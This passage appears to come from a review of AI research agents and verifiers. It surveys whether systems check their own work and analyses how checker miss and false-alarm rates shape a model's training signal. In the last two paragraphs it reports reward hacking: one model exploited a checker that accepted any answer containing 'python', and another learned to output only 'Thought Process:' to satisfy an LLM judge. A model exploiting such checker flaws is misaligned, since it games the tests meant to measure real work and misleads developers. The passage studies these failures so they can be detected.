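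Developers claimed that nine of the systems ran the whole cycle of research and checking on their own. Seven of the nine checked their work by mechanically re-running the same procedure. For another, the developers claimed a check but offered no outside evidence for it. Only one had an external measurement inside the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents. A re-run can show that a number is repeatable, but it can't show whether the experiment measures the right thing.

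Ding and colleagues conclude that self-criticism is not an independent check, and that the clearest successes come from systems in which something other than the model judges the output. FunSearch, for example, uses a language model to propose programs but keeps only those that score well when run. Their survey is small, and the people classifying the systems agreed less about autonomy and novelty than about which files were available. Some systems may also have had checks that went unreported.

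### Training against a noisy checker

When a checker supplies the rewards for training, its error rates also affect what the model learns. If the checker has miss rate m and false alarm rate f, a wrong answer earns the reward with probability m and a right one with probability 1 − f. The benefit of being right is the difference,

1 − m − f.

When the checker's errors are random, this number scales the strength of the training signal. With m = 0.30 and f = 0.05, the signal is 65 per cent as strong as a perfect checker's, so the model still improves, but more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing useful, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

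In some experiments, models improved despite many random errors in their rewards. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which leaves a signal of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. But the formula does not fully predict the outcome, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, even though the signal was higher, at 0.4.

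Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous because they lead to reward hacking. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Reward hacking also happens without deliberate sabotage. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened as if they were about to reason, and 94 per cent of the outputs from a model trained against it were just the words "Thought Process:".

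A low miss rate before training is little reassurance, because training can turn a rare mistake that the checker misses into the model's usual answer. To notice this in time, developers have to keep comparing the checker's verdicts with ground truth on the model's current answers.
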